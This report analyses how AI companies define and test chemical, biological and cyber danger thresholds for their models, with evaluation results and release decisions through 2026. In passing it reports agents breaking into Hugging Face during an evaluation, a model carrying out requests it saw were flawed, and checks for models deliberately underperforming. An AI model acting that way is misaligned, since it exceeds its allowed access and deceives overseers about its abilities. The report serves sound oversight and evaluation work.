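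The companies agree much less if the agent could kill only 200 people. The model would still fit OpenAI's description of High, which covers known threats without setting a minimum number of deaths for each one. Google would probably place the model at the TCL, so the model would still need deployment safeguards. At Anthropic, the answer depends on whether the agent has "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The summary of Anthropic's 2025 threshold did not include that condition and covered help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in general. Adding the condition allows Anthropic to decide that this model is below CB-1.

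Now suppose that a model gives novices little help but enables a wealthy team of experts to create a dangerous new agent. OpenAI would place it at Critical. Anthropic would place it at CB-2 only if it replaced the scarce specialist through the whole process. Google's CCL might not apply, because a team with millions of dollars may have more than "medium" resources. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, since a model that can do advanced biology can usually explain basic biology too, and would reach the CCL that way. But Google still has no threshold for when a model becomes dangerous in the hands of well-funded experts.

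### Does vague wording leave the decision to the company?

The answers in these examples depend on how each company interprets its own words, such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) argues that OpenAI's High threshold could refer to a model that enables 0.01% of novices to create a weapon or one that enables all of them. Among a million people with the right background, that range runs from 100 potential attackers to a million.

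Anthropic's own descriptions of CB-1 also vary. Its policy covers models that "significantly help" people make or obtain a weapon and deploy it. In its summary of the findings on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes CB-1 as the ability to "meaningfully help" someone synthesise a known weapon, and doesn't mention deployment. Anthropic may have just shortened the definition, but a reader can't tell which test it applied.

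This flexibility is a concern because the companies have a financial interest in releasing their models. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critique of the company's October 2024 rewrite, says the changes made the policy "more subjective, qualitative, and ambiguous". The critique notes that the chief executive has a strong incentive to deploy, and asks why Anthropic needed more flexibility after a year in which it had presumably learned more about the risks.

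In its 2024 policy rewrite, Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and instead required staff to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. It said that fixed tests go out of date and could miss new risks, or could be stricter than the real danger required. It also found that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

Later results support this. On a virology test where experts averaged 0.22, Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 and two earlier Claude models scored even higher. If Anthropic had set its threshold at the expert average, the test could no longer distinguish between new models, and would show little about whether any of them could guide a person through real laboratory work.

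This is a good argument against writing test scores into a policy, but a weaker one against putting any numbers in the thresholds. A company could, for example, set the threshold at a model that would enable one in a hundred science graduates to make a known weapon within a year on a stated budget. Staff could then replace the tests as often as they liked without changing the definition. Anthropic has already done part of this. Its 2024 appendix set a time limit for the attacker, and CB-2 now gives rough figures for the team's budget and number of specialists.

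The main difficulty is that nobody can measure the true success rate, since no company can ask volunteers to build a real weapon. Anthropic says that the step from measured uplift to real-world risk depends on things that are hard to quantify, such as practical laboratory skill and access to materials. Any figure would therefore be an estimate, and a company that wanted to release a model could choose a low one. Even so, an outside expert could challenge an estimate much more easily than a company's interpretation of "significantly", for example by arguing that the true rate was three in a hundred rather than one in a thousand.

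The revised CB-2 threshold is much clearer than the old one about who the attackers are and what the model must do for them, but it is probably less strict, in that a model must be more capable to cross it.

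## How companies judge whether a model has crossed a chemical or biological threshold

No company can test its model on a real weapons project. Staff instead work out what tasks an attacker would have to do, test the model on written or harmless versions of them, and estimate how much the model would help in a real attack.

When models were weaker, a company could use a simple test to show that a model hadn't crossed the threshold, because a model that fails basic virology questions can't guide anyone through making a virus. Since mid-2025, the leading models have passed many of these simple tests. Passing doesn't prove that a model could help with a real attack, but it means the company can no longer use the test to rule that out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each reached this point with at least one model.

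### The threat model

An assessment starts with a threat model, which describes who might attempt an attack, what steps they would take and where they would probably fail. Google DeepMind (2026) begins its safety process with threat modelling, followed by evaluations, mitigations and monitoring. According to AI News' *Examining Google DeepMind AI bioresilience push*, DeepMind staff try to identify who is most likely to attempt misuse and which bottlenecks currently stop them.

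The obstacles beginners face determine which test results matter. If beginners mostly fail because they can't understand the scientific literature, a model that explains papers well could be dangerous. If they fail because they can't tell why their experiments go wrong, a test of troubleshooting matters more.

Anthropic studies long, multi-step tasks instead of single answers because an attacker needs both knowledge and skill and can fail at many points. As an invented example, suppose a project has ten steps and a beginner has an 80% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all ten is about 11%, but if a model raises the chance at each step to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 35%. If the beginner has no chance at one of the steps, even with the model, help with the other nine makes no difference. A company therefore can't simply average a model's scores on separate tasks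 to measure how dangerous it is.

### Question sets and other automated tests

Automated tests are the easiest kind of evidence to gather. Staff can run them on every new model and compare the scores over time. The table gives the main results for Claude Mythos 5 from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in June. For each test, Anthropic sets a level at which it considers a model's performance notable.

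| Type of test | Notable performance | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | The average expert's score, 0.221 | 0.56 |
| Long virology task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Long virology task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Avoiding the safety screening of DNA orders | Success for all 10 targets | 2 of 10 |
| Predicting how RNA sequences perform | Above the 75th percentile of human participants | Above the 90th percentile |
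| Designing new RNA sequences | Above the 75th percentile of human participants | Above the 75th percentile; one attempt beat the best human |
| Predicting whether harmless viruses assemble | Better than a specialised biology model | Passed |

The tests in the first four rows concern known weapons, and Anthropic uses the others for novel ones. For the RNA tests, it compared the model with 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. These tests use unpublished sequences, so the model can't have memorised the answers in training. Anthropic calls the tests for novel weapons "necessary but insufficient" indicators, because designing a good sequence is only an early part of a long project.

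A score can also change for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the model is. Mythos 5 did slightly worse on the first long virology task than two earlier Claude models, which scored 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and left out small steps that earned marks. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had become less capable.

The larger problem is saturation, when a test no longer distinguishes between models. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that most public question sets on biological risk were saturated by the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In the last row of the table, every model Anthropic tested from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onward beat the specialised biology model.

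Some tests remained difficult for longer. OpenAI reported in early 2026 that GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on a set of questions about fixing laboratory protocols, while experts averaged 54%. But a company that relies on the remaining hard tests may only be measuring what its models are bad at. RAND notes that there are also few tests of whether AI agents can choose and operate specialised biological software for complex design tasks, although an attacker could use an agent for this.

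### Drawing out the model's full ability

A low score is reassuring only if the test measured the best the model can do. Testers therefore usually use a "helpful-only" version that rarely refuses, give it search and other tools, let it reason at length, and run several attempts, a process called *elicitation*.

Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for its red-teaming, its uplift trials and its automated tests on known weapons. It did not compare that version directly with the finished model, but expected their dangerous abilities to be similar. The helpful-only version still showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

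The amount of computing a model may use also matters. In the RNA tests on a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic allowed one million tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes), which cost about $50 at the public price of the equivalent model. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the human participants had two to ten times the resources, and asks Anthropic to show how the score changes with a larger budget.

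Anthropic's results for Mythos 5 suggest this criticism is sound. In one variant of the test, Anthropic doubled the token budget, extended the time limit from two hours to 24, and gave the model graded reports from eight earlier attempts. The model improved on every measure but one. A real team could let a model work for weeks and learn from its mistakes, so the standard two-hour test probably understates what such a team could get from the model.

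Better elicitation can also remove a weakness without changing the model. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5 invented citations and lost track of requirements in long sessions, but the company expects that better software and prompting could largely fix both problems. It would therefore be risky to treat these weaknesses as lasting reasons the model is safe.

### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and rate what they receive. They can ask follow-up questions, notice when a plausible answer is wrong, and find abilities that nobody thought to test. Anthropic's red-teamers worked through the whole process of developing a weapon and scored the model on how much it helped and how feasible its plans were.

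Two biology experts rated Mythos 5 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist or better. Chemistry experts rated its help at or near specialist level in a few areas. A separate panel from the consulting firm Deloitte found it more capable overall than its predecessor, Mythos Preview. But the experts repeatedly had to make the model revise or withdraw overly optimistic plans. Sometimes it identified a scientific flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway.

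These findings are most informative about skilled users. Expert ratings can overstate the help a novice would get, because an expert who spots a serious error can correct it, while a novice might follow the same advice and fail.

They also depend on the judgement of very few people. The *Review* found that Anthropic's human evaluations of Mythos 5.1 may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing its help with chemical weapons. If one of the three was unusually easy to impress, the overall rating could change substantially. The *Review* still agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2, but considers this testing too shallow for more powerful models.

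### Uplift trials with people

The thresholds mostly concern uplift, so the most direct test is an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the trial Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans.

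Anthropic reported in Opus 4's system card that people using the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those using only the internet. A third group used Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, and scored 42%. Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of about 2.5 and Sonnet 4 by about 1.7. Anthropic applied its stronger ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 but not to Sonnet 4.

The trial shows that Opus 4 helped people write much better plans, but not that they could have carried them out. A grader can check whether a plan includes the right steps but can't tell from it whether the author would do them correctly in a laboratory.

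In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of seven companies, only Anthropic had such a trial. OpenAI had published an earlier one in January 2024, which tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the model improved the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Google DeepMind now also uses randomised controlled trials, according to AI News.

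More recent trials have focused on people with more training, because the harder decisions now concern novel weapons. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, though even their best plans were not fully viable. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared seven PhD chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. It reported that the chemists with the model did significantly better, but one unusually strong or weak person among the three could have changed the comparison greatly.

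Anthropic also asked five teams of three to plan a biological catastrophe with Mythos 5. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic describes no comparison group, so the uplift is the teams' own estimate of how much the model helped.

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might replace a top specialist came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed all three teams that had one. Graders estimated the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

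Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is plausible, but all six teams used the model, so nobody knows how large the advantage would have been without it. Six teams is also a very small sample. If the two kinds of team were equally good, non-specialists would take the top two places about one time in five. The result is consistent with the specialists' advantage having disappeared, but it would also not be very surprising if they had kept a modest one.

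### Do models help novices in a laboratory?

The best independent evidence comes from a randomised trial that Active Site, a research organisation, ran in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in early 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience harmless tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet.

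Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The group with AI did better on most of the individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without AI. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a modest disadvantage to more than twice the chance of success.

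The trial is strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. But because only nine people finished, the researchers could have missed a doubling of a very low success rate, and even a small increase could be dangerous if many people attempted an attack. On the other hand, participants worked in a legal, equipped laboratory, while a real attacker would also have to get materials and avoid detection.

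A smaller laboratory trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), with ten participants, also found a positive but statistically insignificant effect. By contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a large effect when novices worked on eight sets of biology problems on a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. But they did worse than the models alone, apparently because they didn't get the full benefit of the models.

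Together these studies suggest that written tests greatly overstate how much a model helps a beginner with physical work. Troubleshooting is one likely reason, because a beginner whose cells die may not know which details to report and so can't ask the question the model could answer.

The Active Site participants used models from about the time of Opus 4, several generations behind those available in December 2026, so the trial is a better check on the decisions companies made in 2025 than on the risk from today's models. On the virology questions with images, Mythos 5 now scores about two and a half times as high as the average expert. Newer models may also be better at asking a confused user for missing details, and people have had more practice using them. None of these laboratory trials tested experienced biologists, so they provide no evidence on whether a model could help an expert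 team develop a novel weapon.

### Early warnings and the final judgement

OpenAI's warning scores and Google's alert thresholds can give staff some notice before a model crosses a chemical or biological threshold. In August 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, more than a year before the question arose of whether Gemini 4 Argon had reached the CCL itself.

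Staff combine the test results, the experts' ratings and their experience with earlier models, and the company then makes a judgement. Warning scores don't decide the outcome by themselves. Mythos 5 passed only two of Anthropic's four warning levels for known weapons, but Anthropic still treated it as having reached CB-1. The table shows the main judgements so far.

| Model | Date | Threshold | Company's conclusion |
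|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Anthropic's earlier version of CB-1 | Could not rule it out |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | OpenAI's High | Treated as High without definitive evidence |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | CB-1 | Treated as met |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | CB-2 | Not met, but with much less certainty than before |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Google's CBRN CCL | Could not rule it out |

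Anthropic was the first to introduce safeguards because it could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. With Opus 4, it wrote that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" and described the safeguards as "precautionary and provisional". It later repeated this explanation, saying that as scores improved, it could no longer be confident that the model would not help people who have a basic scientific education make chemical or biological weapons.

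Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and use a computer to complete tasks. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for High.

Google took longer to reach this position. In July 2026 Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios in *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that Google's models had not yet reached the threshold. She said the company would not launch a model that was reaching a CCL without appropriate mitigations. Three months later, Google reported in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that it could not rule out that the new model had reached the threshold. Its assessment included separate reviews of the CCL and the lower TCL, outside testing, and a check on whether the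 model was deliberately underperforming.

### From "has crossed" to "cannot rule out"

The companies wrote their if-then rules for clear crossings, but all three have acted before establishing that a model had the dangerous ability.

They had good reasons. The quick tests could no longer show that the models were safe, and a trial large enough to settle the question would take months. The Active Site study, for example, was published about six months after its participants finished, when newer models were already available. A company that waited for such evidence would have to either delay every release or sell a possibly dangerous model in the meantime. Leaving out safeguards that were needed could also result in an epidemic, a much greater harm than the worse answers some legitimate biologists would get because of unneeded safeguards.

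The Active Site trial suggests that the 2025 decisions were precautionary, because it found no large benefit to novices from models of that period. That doesn't make the decisions mistakes, since Anthropic and OpenAI had rising test scores and no comparable laboratory evidence at the time, and the trial doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

Acting before a crossing is confirmed makes the rule safer but less informative. A company that "could not rule out" a crossing might be describing a model that has just begun to pass the tests or one that far exceeds the threshold. Opus 4 and Mythos 5 fall in the same category for known weapons, although Anthropic released them more than a year apart and Mythos 5 is much more capable. A company that already has the required safeguards also has less reason to investigate further. Anthropic says it may then analyse a crossing in less detail, because the question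 has become "less load-bearing" for its view of the overall risk.

This is reasonable if the safeguards work equally well against every model above the threshold. But a more capable model would do more damage if someone got past the safeguards, so the company still needs to know how far above the threshold its model is.

The new approach also requires a company to decide how much doubt is enough to treat a model as having crossed the threshold. Nobody can rule out that a model might help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish how probable a crossing must be before they treat it as real. Two companies could therefore look at the same results and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking its own rule.

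### Two standards of proof for Mythos 5

Anthropic applied different standards to its two thresholds in the same document. It said it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. It concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, even though it placed the model "near the border" and thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

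If an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has the ability in question, the model counts as having crossed the threshold when the company has to show that it is safe, but not when someone has to show that it is dangerous. Anthropic never gave a probability for Mythos 5, but its description of the evidence suggests that the model would have counted as CB-2 under the standard the company used for CB-1.

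gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* argues that the difficulty of measurement creates a bias towards "not crossed". The most convincing evidence for CB-2 would be a team using the model to develop a working novel weapon, which nobody can safely or legally attempt. The evidence will therefore always be incomplete, and a company that waits for proof could keep finding that its models are below the threshold however capable they become. Anthropic itself lists its inability to test the model's designs in a laboratory as a further limitation when it explains why Mythos 5 falls short. But untested designs might work, so this is a reason for uncertainty and not for either conclusion.

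Anthropic also has better arguments. Mythos 5 mostly combined and extended published work, and rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It also tended to accept a user's flawed assumptions instead of challenging them. If a team still needs an expert to choose between the model's ideas and catch its mistakes, the model has not fully replaced that expert.

Anthropic adds that AI models tend to do worse in practice than on well-defined tests. The Active Site results support this for novices. Anthropic also argues that people need scientific and AI expertise to get the best out of a model. This is less convincing at the CB-2 threshold, because the well-funded team it describes could hire a skilled AI user far more easily than it could recruit a top weapons specialist.

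Anthropic's main defence is that it restricted the model without waiting to find that it had formally crossed the threshold. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with new classifiers that restrict advanced biology research, and gave only vetted users access to its full abilities. The company kept the same biological safeguards for the next version, Fable 5.1, when it again judged "with some uncertainty" that the underlying model was below CB-2. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had stated with much more confidence that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not help even well-resourced groups produce novel weapons. Anthropic changed its safeguards as its confidence fell, although its formal finding stayed the same.

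Mowshowitz expects companies to keep treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it is obviously dangerous, whatever the exact wording, and to keep finding ways around the threshold when a crossing seems harmless. He thinks the recent release decisions were good, but he wants companies to follow their thresholds even when they believe a crossing shouldn't count, because they will be tempted to find excuses when they are in a hurry to release a model.

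His concern applies strongly to CB-2, because Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 at its own discretion. If Anthropic had used the same standard of proof for CB-2 as for CB-1, its policy would have required stronger protections than those it had promised for known weapons alone.

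## Cyberattack thresholds and the first models to reach them

Cyberattacks are easier to test than biological weapons. Nobody can lawfully build a pathogen to find out whether a model's design works, but a tester can give a model a copy of a real web browser and see whether the model breaks into it. So a company can get fairly close to direct proof that a model has crossed a cyber threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have cyber thresholds. Anthropic has none, and reserves its thresholds for harms it considers more catastrophic.

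### The wording of the thresholds

The thresholds use some terms from computer security. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a system do something it shouldn't, and an *exploit* is a working method of using that flaw. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't know about, so they have had no chance to fix it. A *hardened* system has extra protections that limit what an attacker can do even after finding a flaw.

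| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the search for useful vulnerabilities and their exploitation | Apply High security controls; add misuse safeguards before external release; add safeguards against misaligned behaviour for large-scale internal use; help improve cyberdefence |
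| OpenAI Critical | Using tools but with no person helping, find zero-days at every level of severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal" | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard; keep the risk sufficiently low during development as well as after release |
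| Google DeepMind cyber CCL | Give "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add to expected harm at a severe scale | Add deployment safeguards, write a safety case and review the residual risk before external release; Google also recommends moderate weight security |

The High threshold is mainly about the number of attacks a model makes possible. A criminal group with five skilled hackers can attack only a few companies at a time, but if a model could do the hackers' work, the same group could attack hundreds. A model could reach High even if it only exploited well-known flaws that companies had neglected to fix, as long as it worked reliably without an expert.

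OpenAI has described this threshold in different ways. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes a High model as one that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The zero-day condition is stricter than anything in the framework's definition of High and close to its definition of Critical. The assistance condition is looser, because the framework's examples involve automating the work, not just helping with it. A model good at advising human hackers could therefore be High under the December 2025 description but fall short of the framework's examples.

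Critical is about attacks that defenders have not seen before. A model can reach this threshold in two ways. The first is to find zero-days and develop working exploits, including the most severe kinds, that affect many systems. The model must do this without needing an expert to point it towards the weak part of a program. The second way, which does not require zero-days, is to invent a new way of attacking a hardened network and carry out the whole attack after a user has told it only what outcome they want.

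Neither OpenAI threshold includes a baseline, so staff have to find out what the model can do but don't have to estimate how well an attacker would have managed without it. Google's CCL depends on uplift, so its staff have to make that estimate and decide whether the extra harm would be "severe", a word Google does not define. OpenAI's wording is easier to test, although "reasonably hardened" and "critical systems" are still open to interpretation.

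OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists three disasters that the company's cyber safeguards should prevent: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs many billions of dollars. For each one, staff ask whether the model reduces the skill, time, money or effort an attacker would need. The financial scenario may be well below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, so the company seems to plan for somewhat smaller attacks than its framework strictly covers.

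### Why Critical applies during development

OpenAI can wait until external release to add its safeguards against misuse to a model that reaches the High threshold, but it must add them sooner to one that reaches Critical, even if it never plans to release that model.

The reason is that a High model is dangerous mainly because many outsiders could use it, which they can't do before release. A Critical model could cause severe harm even before release, because a thief could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model itself could attack other systems during a test. OpenAI writes that its approach to Critical models has to withstand misalignment and malicious people inside and outside the company, and it names its own infrastructure as a possible target.

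In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. After retrospective tests, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in, but it had not applied them to this research work. A rule that covers only external release does not require safeguards for such work. Google's requirement for deployment safeguards has the same limit because it excludes internal use.

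### From hacking puzzles to High

OpenAI's early cyber tests included *capture-the-flag* challenges, which are hacking puzzles in which the player breaks into a small practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 solved 27% of them in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November.

In December OpenAI said it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach High. This was sensible after such a rapid rise, because safeguards take time to build and the next model might have needed them at once. In February 2026 OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks. It strengthened its cyber safeguards with each later launch and still placed GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, at High.

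By September OpenAI had retired its internal capture-the-flag test and another test it had used to assess the High threshold, because models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to be useful. It needed tests on real software to decide whether a model had reached the Critical threshold.

### How OpenAI judged that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's tests of Astra in early August 2026 showed a large improvement within a few days. On 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and it announced this the next day. It then gathered evidence until 1 September, when it confirmed the rating.

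One of the public tests, ExploitBench, contains 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of a browser that runs code from websites. Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI warned that this score might be inflated, because Astra may have seen old vulnerabilities in its training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given and then succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public after the end of Astra's training data. On this version, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-days during the test.

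The table compares the two models on other tests. Irregular, an outside security company, ran the last two.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without seeing their source code, with four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Attack software similar to parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
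| CyScenarioBench | Complete a long attack scenario at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The most important evidence came from two longer trials on widely used, hardened software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In the other trial, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of an operating system within 12 hours.

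These trials match the Critical definition closely in some respects, because the exploits worked, they relied on zero-days, and people gave Astra almost no help. It is less clear that they covered "many" critical systems, since OpenAI describes only one browser and one operating system. Irregular's tests add some breadth, because Astra also found zero-days in mobile phones and cloud databases.

However, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model's successes did not extend to fully hardened systems, although its offensive use could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in FrontierCyber. Irregular's results might differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI gave the model more help from software and other agents, or because the two companies mean different things by "hardened".

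OpenAI could have used Irregular's findings to argue that Astra fell short of the definition and should stay at High, but it chose the stricter classification. That decision was reasonable because the browser and operating system trials directly demonstrated the ability that worried the company, and a model that succeeded in both can probably succeed elsewhere.

### Release and the British test

OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and developers over the following days. On 22 September it added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it treated as High. A week later, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported that GPT-6.1 was likely to face delays. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November.

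On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published a test that is directly relevant to the Critical rating. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Security specialists had reviewed the network's design, and the institute had not deliberately planted a way in. The models had to find a route and complete the attack without human help.

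GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run was $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

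The test was easier than a real attack in three ways. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The missing security team probably matters most for a well-defended company, because staff who noticed an intruder in the first hour could disconnect the affected computers. The setup error makes the success rate harder to interpret, but it can't explain the whole result if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and still failed.

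The figure of $168 per target is the price of running a model without safeguards. An attacker could afford to attack thousands of targets at that price, but would first have to defeat the safeguards or steal the model. Thesis9 similarly points out that the test does not show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company.

The AI Security Institute said the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The result is particularly relevant to the part of the definition about complete attacks on hardened targets, which OpenAI's trials on single programs did not test as directly. It came three months after GPT-6 Astra's release, too late to inform OpenAI's decision. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

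### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

OpenAI made four promises about Critical models in its framework. The table sets them beside what it did with Astra.

| Framework text | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and controls of a Critical standard | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls; continued work that did |
| Sufficiently reduce the risk during development | Isolated test environments, encrypted the saved versions of the model, and monitored all work in which Astra used tools |
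| Sufficiently reduce the risk before release | Judged on 1 September that its safeguards were good enough; limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities |
| "Expect" to update the framework before any model reached Critical | Released Astra without updating it |

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's delay of Astra as perhaps the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. But some of the delay had a different cause. OpenAI paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, and attributes that pause to the Hugging Face break-in. It also held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra, and restarted the main one on 28 August once it had new security requirements in place.

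Because of the Critical finding, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of Astra on 7 August from training and evaluations to every task in which the model used tools. It also applied its strictest security level to all work on Astra. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that a significant number of tasks were still on hold because they did not meet the new rules. If monitoring identified a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

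Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. Whether the slowdown went far enough depends on how one reads "halt further development". Read literally, the phrase required OpenAI to stop all work on Astra, which it did not do. But the halt applies only until OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, which it could do before installing them. If it had specified them by 7 August, the framework allowed it to continue compliant work.

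OpenAI could also argue that the halt did not apply in August, because it had not yet established that Astra was Critical. When it did so on 1 September, it had already strengthened its protections. The framework requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI *forecasts* will reach Critical, but is unclear on whether a forecast also triggers the halt.

Outsiders can't settle the question, because OpenAI has not published a Critical standard with an effective date. It described many new controls in August, but said on 18 August that it had "defined and started implementing" its stronger requirements over the previous weeks. This suggests that OpenAI was still defining some of those requirements while some work on Astra continued. The missed framework update mattered because it could have set the standard in advance.

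On balance, OpenAI's conduct fits the rule's purpose better than its wording. The company restricted risky work before it was certain that the model was Critical, and it delayed its largest training run until the new requirements were in place. But it could keep developing Astra only under a generous reading of "halt". It released the model 27 days after saying that it could not rule out Critical, and the framework gave outsiders no way to check whether that was long enough.

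### Early access for vetted defenders

Cyber safeguards are harder to design than biological ones because people who want to fix a security flaw often have to write an exploit first, to prove that an attacker could use it. A company that allows all requests for exploits helps criminals, but blocking them all would also block many of the people who protect hospitals, banks and power grids.

OpenAI gives different users different versions of the service. It announced in December 2025 that it would offer tiered access to qualifying defenders, and the programme is now called Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak. Organisations apply on behalf of their teams, and individuals can verify their identity and request access. To use Daybreak Blue, the tier for advanced defensive work, members must also turn on stronger account security; otherwise they get only standard access. OpenAI limits access for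 high-risk organisations and countries.

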